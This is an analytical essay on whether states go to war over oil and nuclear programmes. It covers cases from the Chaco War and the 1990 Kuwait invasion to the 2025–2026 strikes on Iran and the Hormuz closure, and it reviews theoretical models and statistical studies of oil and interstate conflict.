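In *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, Chardell argues that Saddam invaded mainly because of what he thought the end of the Cold War meant for Iraq. In a February 1990 speech, Saddam predicted that the United States would dominate world politics for about five years, until Japan and Europe restored a balance. He expected Israel to start a new war during those years, with American support. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraqi intelligence was now reporting plans for another surprise attack. In April, Saddam threatened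 to use chemical weapons to burn half of Israel if it struck first.

Saddam also had a real reason to distrust Washington, because the Reagan administration had secretly sold arms to Iran in the mid-1980s, during the Iran-Iraq War. According to Chardell, Saddam had concluded by the summer of 1990 that Kuwait was overproducing as part of an American plot to weaken Iraq before an Israeli attack. Meierding reaches a similar conclusion from the regime's records. She thinks Saddam was wrong about the plot but sincerely believed that the United States wanted to overthrow him and that taking Kuwait was his only way to survive. He later considered the Gulf War a victory because he was still in power.

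Saddam believed that Washington was already plotting against him, so he had little reason to take American statements as friendly permission. This makes it less likely that American diplomats caused the invasion by seeming not to care. MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1991) recounts that on 24 July a State Department spokesperson said the United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait. The next day the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam that her government took no position on his border dispute. Critics later blamed her for encouraging him, although ADST's *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie* (2016) says she repeated the policy that countries should settle such disputes peacefully.

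It is less clear how Saddam Hussein expected the United States to react. Informed Comment suggests he thought the memory of Vietnam would stop it from fighting. *Saddam Hussein and the US Origins of the First Gulf War* concludes from the records that he expected a fast and forceful response. Either belief could have led him to invade if he thought he would otherwise lose power.

The records are good evidence that Saddam feared the United States, but they do not rule out that he also wanted Kuwait's oil. Chardell quotes him telling a visitor that "the battle is broader than Kuwait", but he said this in autumn 1990, when he needed to justify an invasion that most Arab governments had condemned. If he had only wanted to stop Kuwait's overproduction, he could have seized the border oilfield and the two islands and bargained from there, but he annexed the whole country. Chardell could answer that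 Saddam wanted to get rid of a royal family he thought was working for his enemies.

### Whether this was a war for oil

Meierding says a state will attempt an oil gambit only if it believes it faces a threat to its existence that foreign oil could help it resist, has an oil-producing neighbour it can defeat, and has tried every other way of getting oil or money. Kuwait was clearly such a neighbour, and if the captured records are a fair guide, Iraq believed it faced such a threat. It is more doubtful that Iraq had tried every alternative. In 1990 it still had an army of about a million men and expensive weapons programmes, and it could have cut both before invading Kuwait.

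Colgan, in the roundtable, does not see why the invasion of Kuwait falls outside Meierding's own definition of a classic oil war, a severe conflict in which states fight to obtain oil. He accepts that Iraq had other motives, but says the same is true of every state that goes to war. Ashford thinks Meierding's categories exclude oil wars by definition. They leave out minor conflicts over oil because too few people die, and oil campaigns because a larger war was already under way. She would simply say that oil grabs are extremely rare.

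Meierding replies that her question was whether states start wars to get oil, so it matters whether a war was already under way. She allows that Kuwait may be an exception and could be called a classic oil war. She also corrects Colgan's claim that Iraqi forces briefly entered Saudi Arabia in search of more oil. The fighting he seems to mean was at the border town of Khafji in January 1991, more than forty miles from the nearest Saudi oilfields. Iraq aimed to draw the coalition into a ground battle with heavy losses.

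Colgan and Ashford make the stronger argument about Kuwait. Saddam's fear explains why he wanted more money and control over Kuwait's output, but he invaded to get them. Without oil, Kuwait could not have driven down the oil price or paid Iraq's debts, and Iraq would have had little reason to conquer it, despite its old territorial claim. The invasion is the closest to a classic resource war of all the conflicts since 1912 in Meierding's study.

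### The American-led war of 1991

The United States sent more than 500,000 troops to the Gulf, and in early 1991 it led a coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush had told Congress on 11 September 1990 that Iraq held about 10% of the world's proven oil reserves and would control twice as much if it kept Kuwait. He warned that Iraq could then bully its neighbours, who held most of the rest. The secret directive he signed in January 1991 to authorise the war also began with a statement that access to Gulf oil and the security of friendly states there were vital American interests. Because Bush cited oil in secret as well as in public, it is hard to dismiss his public statements about it as a way to win voters' support for the war.

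Iraq would still have had to sell its oil, and the United States did not try to keep any of Kuwait's. American leaders were more worried that Iraq would push up prices and spend the income on weapons. They therefore feared that Kuwait's oil would shift power toward Iraq. Meierding accepts that states may fight to stop one country from controlling too much of the world's oil, and gives the 1991 war as an example. Ashford calls it a war "fought over, if not exactly for, oil".

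Bush also wanted to reverse the conquest of a United Nations member and to weaken Iraq's chemical and nuclear programmes. These aims might have led to sanctions even if Kuwait had had no oil, but probably not to a war on this scale. For years, American leaders had been prepared to fight over Gulf oil. According to *Explaining the Oil Wars Myth*, a chapter of Meierding's book, Henry Kissinger suggested in 1974 that the United States might seize foreign oil if Arab producers threatened to strangle the industrial world. In 1980 President Carter announced that the United States would respond forcefully to any attempt to interrupt the flow of oil from the Gulf.

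Of Meierding's four obstacles, the international response did the most to defeat Iraq. The Iraqi army overran Kuwait in about two days and captured its oil industry largely intact, but a United Nations embargo stopped Iraq from selling the oil. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells as they retreated.

This weakens one of Meierding's recommendations. She argues that oil-producing countries will not try to seize each other's fields, so the United States does not need forces in the Gulf to deter them. But if conquest is unprofitable partly because outsiders will reverse it, reducing outside forces could make it more attractive. In 1961, Britain sent troops to protect Kuwait after Iraq claimed it, and Iraq did not invade, though it may never have intended to. Meierding can reply that the American presence also made Saddam more certain that the United States meant to overthrow him.

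### How oil got the blame for the Chaco War

Bolivia and Paraguay fought from 1932 to 1935 over the Chaco, a hot, dry plain between them. *Bolivia and the Chaco War*, a review of a book by Robert Niebuhr, gives estimates of 86,000 to 100,000 deaths from combat and disease, from a combined population of roughly three million. Many Latin Americans blamed foreign oil companies. They said the American company Standard Oil had pushed Bolivia into the war and its rival Royal Dutch Shell had backed Paraguay, because both companies wanted the oil they thought lay under the Chaco.

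*Fuel for Conspiracy* (Roniger and Senkman 2019) traces the Chaco War to a much older border dispute. Bolivia based its claim on the boundaries of a Spanish colonial court, and Paraguay on royal ordinances and long possession. The two countries negotiated from the 1880s to the 1920s without success. In 1907 they agreed to divide the region, leaving part of it to Argentine arbitration, but Bolivia rejected the agreement in 1910 and set up military posts beyond the agreed line.

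Past defeats made Bolivia and Paraguay less willing to compromise. Bolivia had lost its coast to Chile in the War of the Pacific, and President Daniel Salamanca hoped victory would restore national pride and open a river route to the Atlantic. Paraguay had lost much of its land and population in its 1864–1870 war against Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, and the Chaco made up more than half of its remaining territory.

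Some people had reasons to spread the oil story whether or not they believed it. According to Meierding, the American politician Huey Long used it to attack Standard Oil, both governments used it to win foreign support, and Salamanca's opponents used it against him. It also gave ordinary Bolivians an explanation for a disaster that seemed senseless. The Uruguayan writer Eduardo Galeano was still repeating it decades later.

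Oil did have some bearing on the war. Standard Oil had wells in Bolivia, west of the disputed plain, and a port on the Paraguay River would have made it easier to export the oil. Meierding accepts that the war happened partly because Bolivia wanted a transport route. Even Tristán Marof, the exiled Bolivian communist who did much to spread the oil story, wrote in 1934 that Bolivia was fighting partly for a port. But a landlocked country would have wanted a port anyway, and the border dispute had begun long before the companies arrived.

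### The dispute over Iraq in 2003

The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is harder to judge because many of the documents are still secret. Vitalis recalls in *Oilcraft* that protesters marched behind "No Blood for Oil" banners and that the Bush administration and its supporters worked hard to deny the charge. *Misperceiving U.S. Foreign Policy in the Gulf* puts more weight on Iraq's supposed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its defiance of sixteen United Nations resolutions. It adds that the administration probably manipulated some of the intelligence.

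Alan Greenspan, the former head of the American central bank, wrote in 2007 that the 2003 Iraq war was largely about oil. He then explained that he had supported the war because Saddam threatened world oil supplies, but that this was not the administration's stated motive. American companies did not take over Iraq's oil industry, and Chinese, Russian and European firms won many of the contracts Iraq auctioned in 2009. This is only weak evidence against a plan to seize the oil, since the occupation went much worse than American leaders had expected.

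Meierding concedes that the Bush administration may have wanted a new Iraqi government partly to change how Iraq used its oil. Oil would then have been a motive for the invasion, even if the United States was not trying to seize oilfields. But the United States had accepted Saddam's control of Iraqi oil for the twelve years since the Gulf War, so oil alone does not explain why it invaded in 2003. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders were much less willing to tolerate a hostile government that they thought had weapons of mass destruction.

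### Other ways oil can lead to war

Colgan's much higher count of oil-related wars includes wars with less direct links to oil, such as the fear that a single state will dominate the oil market, as in 1991. In *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, Colgan (2010) argues that oil-exporting states with revolutionary governments are especially likely to get into conflicts, and he counts Saddam's Iraq among them. Oil money had paid for the army that invaded Kuwait in 1990, though Saddam was short of oil money when he attacked.

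The political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes "greedy" states, which will fight for more than they need to be secure, from states that fight only when their security depends on it. On Chardell's account, Saddam's Iraq would be closer to the second type, even though it was the aggressor. In his work on oil, Glaser also worries that countries that don't want to seize anyone's oilfields may still alarm others. China, for example, may build a larger navy to protect its tankers, and the United States may see that navy as a threat.

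### Venezuela in January 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Venezuelan officials put the death toll at about 100, far below the usual threshold for a war.

In December, before the raid, President Trump announced a blockade of tankers under American sanctions and demanded that Venezuela return oil, land and other assets that he said it had stolen from the United States. On the day of the raid he said that the United States would run Venezuela for a while and that American oil companies would spend billions of dollars repairing its oil industry. The next day Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that America did not need Venezuela's oil but would not let America's adversaries control the industry.

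Leaders usually deny that they are fighting for oil, so Trump's openness is fairly strong evidence that oil mattered to him. But Meierding points out that leaders may also exaggerate an oil motive, because voters like the idea of getting something out of a war. Oil was probably one of several motives, since the administration wanted to stop drug trafficking and remove a hostile ruler too. Its deliberations are not public, and it is too early to say whether Trump would have ordered the raid without the oil motive.

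By Meierding's classification, the raid was at most an oil spat, yet it removed a president and gave Washington a great deal of influence over Venezuela's oil exports. The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to how much a state can gain by force. The United States avoided the burden of occupying Venezuela by leaving Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, in charge and pressing her to cooperate. But the obstacle to investment remained. Within a week of the raid, Darren Woods, the head of ExxonMobil, told Trump at the White House that Venezuela was "uninvestable" under its existing laws.

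### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In 2024 about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, roughly a fifth of what the world used. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran attacked merchant ships and warned others to stay out of the strait. Tanker traffic fell to a small fraction of its normal level within days, and the price of oil rose above $100 a barrel in March. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could send some of their oil through pipelines to ports outside the strait, but Kuwait and Qatar had no such route. Members of the International Energy Agency agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, equal to about 20 days of the strait's normal traffic.

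Iran closed the strait as a way of fighting a war that had begun mainly for other reasons, including its nuclear programme. The loss of oil then affected the course of the war. Trump made the ceasefire he announced in April conditional on Iran reopening the strait.

Eugene Gholz and Daryl Press, whom Meierding cites, argued that the oil market could make up for most interruptions and that American forces in the Gulf did little to prevent the closure of Hormuz. The closure in 2026 cut off more oil than the market could quickly replace, but they seem to have been right about the forces, which did not keep the strait open despite being there in strength. Meierding's main claim also held up. Japan, South Korea, India and China all depended heavily on oil from the Gulf, and none of them attacked another country to replace it. They used their stocks, paid higher prices and looked for other sellers,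 which Japan had not been able to do in 1941.

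## Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have used force against other countries' nuclear programmes more openly than against any other technology. The attacker usually wants to prevent a sudden shift in power, not to take over the programme. But most countries that tried to build a bomb never had their programmes attacked, including the two whose programmes most worried the United States in the early Cold War.

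A country can make the explosive material for a nuclear bomb in two ways. Centrifuges can enrich uranium, raising the share of the rare isotope uranium-235 from under 1% to about 90%. Or a reactor can turn uranium into plutonium, which another plant extracts from the used fuel. A reactor is a large building that a few aircraft can destroy, but centrifuges are harder to bomb because they fit inside a tunnel.

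### The Soviet Union, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Some American officials wanted to preserve this monopoly by force. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The government instead sought a treaty through the Baruch Plan of June 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working.

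The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States less of an advantage than it seemed to. The United States had about 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, and only about thirty aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30–40% of Soviet industry, but doubted that this would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

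A raid on the Soviet nuclear sites alone was hardly possible, because American intelligence knew little about where they were. In July 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, and it repeated this estimate five days before the first Soviet test. The United States had much less reason to attack while its government believed the bomb was still four years away.

After the test, the policy paper NSC 68 (April 1950) considered a surprise attack and advised against it, arguing that many Americans would find it repugnant and that it would not force the Soviet government to give in. The moral objection may well have been sincere, but its influence is hard to judge because the military case for an attack was so weak.

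### China, 1963–1964

China was much less able to hurt the United States, and American officials considered an attack more seriously. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, compared several options for stopping China's nuclear programme, including an overt air raid and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. He estimated that even a successful attack would delay the programme by only four or five years, and he doubted that the United States had found all the important sites. He also thought that a Chinese bomb would change little, because American nuclear forces were so much stronger that China would be afraid to use it. He concluded that stopping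 the programme was not worth major political damage or military risk.

President Johnson's senior advisers agreed on 15 September that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They left open bombing the sites if war with China began for another reason. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

Johnson was right to worry about missed targets. American analysts expected China to build a plutonium bomb and suspected that it had a reactor at Baotou. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts thought was not ready. A raid on Baotou alone would probably not have prevented the test.

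### The raid on Osirak in 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs. He wanted to strike before Iraq loaded the fuel, because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iran had bombed the site in September 1980 but had done little damage.

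Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid, and the United States withheld some fighter aircraft from Israel for a few months.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but it is less clear that the raid held back Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium, and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid caused Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. It also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

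According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid. The article uses the raid to illustrate what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military success makes the attacker less safe in the long run.

There is no good single figure for how long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, because the answer depends on whether Saddam would have started a weapons programme anyway. If he would have, losing the reactor slowed him down, but if not, the raid brought a bomb closer. The Gulf War of 1991, which Iraq provoked by invading Kuwait, and the inspections that followed stopped the programme. Bombing alone was not enough, since air planners had only two nuclear sites on their list when the war began and inspectors later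 found more than twenty.

### The Syrian reactor in 2007

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it. The CIA was confident that the building was a reactor, but had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel, acting alone, destroyed the reactor on the night of 5–6 September, before it could start operating.

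Syria did not retaliate. Israel said nothing in public about the raid until 2018, so President Bashar al-Assad could deny that he had lost anything important and did not have to respond. Syria cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

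Syria apparently never rebuilt the reactor, which makes this the most successful of the attacks. But Syria had only one secret reactor and depended on foreigners to build it, and its civil war began less than four years after the attack. A nuclear programme with thousands of trained people and its own centrifuge factories is much harder to destroy.

### The attack on Iran in June 2025

Iran was such a country. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By the standard formula for enrichment, reaching 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach bomb grade. American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months if it decided to, but did not think it had decided to.

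Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before a planned round of talks between Iran and the United States. Israel said it aimed to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, though it also bombed missile bases and killed senior officers and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Fordow lies under a mountain, and only American aircraft could carry bombs heavy enough to threaten it.

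Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It also fired at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and killed nobody. A ceasefire began on 24 June. The Iranian government counted about 1,060 Iranian deaths, nearly 800 of them in the armed forces, so the conflict probably falls just short of the usual threshold for an interstate war.

President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the programme. Fortune (2025) reported that an early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at only a few months. A Pentagon spokesman later said it was closer to two years. According to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, American agencies concluded that Iran would now need nine months to a year to build a bomb. That is roughly six months more than before the attack. But the estimate counts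 from a decision to build one, so it is weak evidence of when Iran would have had a bomb without the attack.

### How far the nuclear programme explains the war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz and firing missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf. An April ceasefire collapsed in July. The Pentagon estimated that by November the war had cost the United States $48.3 billion in military spending.

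Trump has long insisted that the purpose of the war was to prevent an Iranian bomb, and Vice President Vance wrote on 2 March that this was the goal. The talks before the war were about the nuclear programme. According to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), Iran was refusing to end enrichment or hand over its stockpile. The third round of talks that year ended without a deal on 26 February, although the mediators expected technical talks the next week.

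The attackers' choice of targets fits this explanation less well. Ynetnews reports that American strikes concentrated on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry. Israel hit some nuclear facilities, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. After two months of war, American agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. In early April Trump said he did not care about the enriched uranium because it was so far underground.

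Some analysts answer that bombs could safely reach few of the remaining nuclear targets. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, argued that destroying Iran's air defences also reduced the nuclear threat, because Iran would find it harder to protect its sites if it rushed to build a bomb. A new government in Tehran might also have given up the programme. These arguments make the choice of targets compatible with a nuclear motive, but the same targets would fit almost any other reason for wanting a weaker Iran.

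American and Israeli leaders also wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, end its support for armed groups abroad and bring down its government, and Trump showed interest in its oil. Rubio called the war pre-emptive because he expected Israel to attack Iran and Iran then to strike American bases. This was an unusual kind of pre-emption, because he thought an ally was about to attack first. Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed, said there was no evidence that Iran was about to strike first.

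Iran's weakness seems to explain the timing better than a sudden nuclear danger does. Iran had lost many of its air defences in 2025, its ally Hezbollah was weaker, its currency had collapsed, and its government had just killed thousands of protesters. It would probably have recovered some of its strength, making a later attack harder. This is still preventive reasoning, but the feared shift in power came from missiles and air defences as well as a possible bomb.

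Israel and Iran would still have been enemies without the nuclear programme, since they had exchanged strikes in 2024 over other issues. The United States, however, would have had much less reason to fight. The programme was therefore probably necessary for the war of 2026 as it happened, but it explains the decision to attack in June 2025 much better than it explains that war. Internal records that are still closed could change this judgement.

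### What is left of Iran's programme

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* goes through the steps of making a bomb and lists what the strikes destroyed and what Iran may still have.

| Part of the programme | Damage | What Iran may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Processing uranium ore | Only plant destroyed | Existing stocks of processed ore |
| Converting uranium to gas | Only plant destroyed | The option of building a secret one |
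| Centrifuges | Many of about 18,000 working machines probably destroyed | Nearly 4,000 that were not running, and possibly others at undeclared sites |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | Largely intact | Most of it, probably in blocked tunnels at Isfahan |
| Scientists | An estimated 11–20 killed | Many others with training |

The stockpile matters most because, if Iran can dig it out, it can skip the first two steps and could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in roughly a month with fewer than 200 of its better centrifuges. American agencies say they would probably detect any attempt to retrieve the stockpile. David Albright, a former inspector, thinks that killing the scientists has made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb, an effect that counting centrifuges does not measure.

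The attacks have also made the programme harder to monitor. Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025 but have not returned to the bombed ones since, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency's concern about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let inspectors see.

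Iran may also want a bomb more than it did before. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister, he would support building one. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, a study from the Israeli institute INSS, quotes him. Iran has not announced a decision to build a bomb, but it is moving more of its military and nuclear sites underground. In November 2026 CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* gave this as one reason the two countries were considering a third round of strikes.

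### Which programmes states attack

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Some of these attacks happened during wars already under way. For example, the Allies attacked a heavy water plant in Norway during the Second World War, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s.

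Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. They found that this was more likely when the two states had already been in violent conflict, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two states had very different foreign policies. The estimated effect of earlier violent conflict is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Another team reran the analysis and got the same estimate, but they used the same data and did not check its accuracy.

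Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States accepted severe consequences if they thought a rival might use a nuclear weapon or become more aggressive once it had one. This fits Israel's behaviour in 1981 and 2025, but it fits less well with 1994, when the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. American commanders expected a new Korean war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties, and the administration negotiated instead.

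Both findings may be right. Fear of a rival probably determines whether a government considers an attack at all, while the losses it expects affect whether it goes ahead. Too few attacks have occurred to test this well. The record of what governments considered is also uneven, because historians have seen far more American government documents than Soviet or Chinese ones.

### When suspicion leads to war

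An attacker rarely knows how far a nuclear programme has got. In *Known Unknowns*, the model by Debs and Monteiro described earlier, this uncertainty makes war likely. A state that can hide its work may be tempted to finish a bomb before its rival finds out, so the rival may attack on suspicion.

Suppose a state would lose 10 by attacking a rival's nuclear programme and 50 if the rival got the bomb. If an attack is certain to stop the programme, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the programme exists is above 10/50, or 20%. If an attack has only a 40% chance of stopping the programme, the threshold rises to 10/(0.4 × 50), or 50%. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the better preventive attacks work, the more often states will launch them against countries that were not building nuclear weapons. Their main example is Iraq in 2003, which had no active nuclear programme.

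In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a nuclear programme that takes years and whose progress another state can observe only imperfectly. In their model, an early attack is wasteful because the programme might fail anyway, so the threat of war becomes serious only when the bomb seems close.

Suppose again that a state loses 10 by attacking and 50 if its rival gets the bomb, and that an attack is certain to work. Suppose also that an unfinished programme has a 20% chance each year of ending without an attack. If no bomb arrives within the year, waiting saves 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. If one does, the state loses 50 instead of 10, so it is 40 worse off. It should therefore wait until the chance of a bomb within the year reaches about 5%. In practice it can only estimate that chance, so it may attack a programme that would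 have failed anyway or wait too long, as the United States would have done if it had relied on the CIA's estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb.

Both theories fit parts of the record. Israel struck the Iraqi and Syrian reactors shortly before they could start, roughly when Bas and Coe would expect an attack. Iran also looked close to a bomb in 2025. The 2026 attack is harder to explain, since the American estimate of how long Iran needed to build a bomb had grown, although the loss of inspections had made that estimate less reliable.

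### Why most programmes escaped attack

An attack has to delay a rival's bomb long enough to make up for the attacker's losses. If the bomb would cause a state losses of 8 units a year, an attack that causes it losses of 10 units has to delay the bomb by at least 15 months. Many attacks might not achieve that. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks may halt a programme only temporarily, and can drive it underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

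A state may also have better ways to stop a nuclear programme than attacking it. Some countries that looked into building a bomb were American allies, and the United States could threaten to withdraw its protection. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes largely under this sort of pressure. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions. States can also use sabotage. The Stuxnet computer virus, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010 without starting a war.

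An agreement can also delay a bomb. Under the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges. American officials said this lengthened the time Iran needed to make the material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. The estimate of nine months to a year after the bombing of 2025 is not quite comparable, because it includes building the bomb itself. But the deal delayed a bomb by at least as much, and it let inspectors check what Iran was doing. However, either side could leave the deal. Trump withdrew from it in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran later began enriching to 60%.

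## What statistics on many disputes show

Most attempts to build a nuclear bomb never provoked an attack, and most quarrels over oil, rivers and new weapons also ended without a war. Such quarrels are easy to overlook because historians write much more about wars. Statistical studies compare many states over many years, including years when nothing happened. Most studies of strategic assets deal with oil, because there are good records of where it lies and how much each country produces.

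### Oil near a border

The further an army advances from its own border, the harder it is to seize and hold land. If states fight to take oil, they should therefore clash more often with a neighbour whose oil lies close to the border. *The geography of interstate resource wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) tested this using the positions of oilfields around the world.

An earlier version of the study, *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (2013), covers 606 pairs of countries that share a border or lie within 400 miles of each other by sea, mainly for the years 1946–2001. It measures whether each pair had a dispute involving the use of force in a given year. Such disputes include blockades, seizures and border clashes as well as wars, and a pair's average chance of having one was 5.7% a year. The estimates adjust for income, military strength, trade and past conflict, among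 other things. They also compare each country's relations with each of its neighbours, so that a country that is aggressive towards all of them does not distort the result.

| Where the oil is | Estimated chance of force in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has oil | 3.1% |
| Only one has oil, right at the border | 11.6% |
| Both have oil, one at the border and the other very far away | 8.6% |
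| Both have oil, about 70 km from the border | 4.1% |

The effect shrinks quickly with distance. If only one country has oil, the study's coefficients imply a chance of about 8% when its nearest field is 50 km from the border, 6% at 100 km and 3% at 300 km.

Oil at the border gives the neighbour a reason to attack, but it also makes the owner more cautious, because it could lose the field in a war. The first effect is usually larger, because most governments already want to avoid war, so caution can't lower their interest in it by much. Suppose each of two countries has a 3% chance of wanting war in a given year, and one of them finds oil at the border. If the neighbour's chance rises to 8% and the owner's falls to 1%, the chance that at least one of them wants war rises from about 6% to 9%.

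The effect of the oil's distance from the border also suggests that weapons bought with oil money are not the whole explanation, because oil money can buy weapons wherever the oil is. The results also hold for pairs of states in which the oil was discovered after the border was set, so they do not seem to come from the way states drew their borders.

The study's main weakness is that it mostly compares different pairs of neighbours. When Caselli and colleagues looked only at changes over time within each pair, most of the results were no longer statistically significant. Their explanation, that too few countries discovered oil or moved a border during the period, is fair, but the study still can't show that relations between two countries get worse when one of them finds oil near the border.

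### Oil exporters as aggressors

Colgan asked whether oil makes its owner more aggressive. His data cover 170 countries from 1945 to 2001. He calls a country a petrostate if its net oil exports bring in at least 10% of GDP. He calls a government revolutionary if its leader came to power through armed force or mass protest and then made dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership and the role of religion. For an otherwise average country, he estimates the number of disputes it starts each year as follows:

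| | Other government | Revolutionary government |
|---|---|---|
| Not a petrostate | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Petrostate | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Oil by itself makes little difference in these estimates. A revolutionary government without oil starts about 50% more disputes than an ordinary government, and one with oil starts more than three times as many as an ordinary government. According to a New Security Beat review, readers can learn as much about revolutions as about oil from Colgan's later book.

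The result depends on few governments, mostly in the Middle East. Of 804 country-years for petrostates, only 125 were under revolutionary rule. The finding holds without any one of the important countries, such as Iraq or Iran, but the remaining ones have a lot in common. Hagerdal (2021) questions whether the type of government explains so much. He notes that three oil producers with confrontational foreign policies are also among the most frequent targets of American military intervention, while Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have been firm American allies. A government that expects an American attack may behave aggressively for that reason, whether or not it is revolutionary.

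Oil prices seem to matter too. *Oil prices and interstate conflict* (Hendrix, 2017) reanalysed Colgan's data and found that petrostates get into significantly more disputes when oil is expensive. One would expect this if oil money pays for aggression, although Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait when he was short of oil money.

### Total output and output per person

A country's total oil output is a rough measure of how large an army its oil could pay for. Output per person is a better measure of how easily its ruler can buy off or repress opponents at home. Strüver and Wegenast compared the two in *Ex oleo bellare?*. They found that each additional million barrels a day raises a country's odds of starting a dispute by 13–14%. Output per person had no clear effect. They conclude that oil leads to disputes mainly by paying for armies, by making importers reluctant to punish the exporter, and by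 feeding civil wars that spill across borders.

At that rate, producing ten million barrels a day multiplies the odds by about 3.5. But the few countries that have produced that much include the United States and the Soviet Union, which had disputes all over the world for reasons unrelated to oil. The study adjusts for national strength with an index of population, industry and military size, which may not fully account for superpower status.

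Colgan's theory that oil money protects aggressive rulers at home could be right despite the result for output per person, because it predicts a large effect only under revolutionary governments. These ruled in about 16% of country-years, whether or not the country had oil. Averaged over revolutionary and other governments, his estimates come to about 0.14 disputes a year for petrostates and 0.12 for other countries. A study that does not separate the two kinds of government could easily miss such a small difference.

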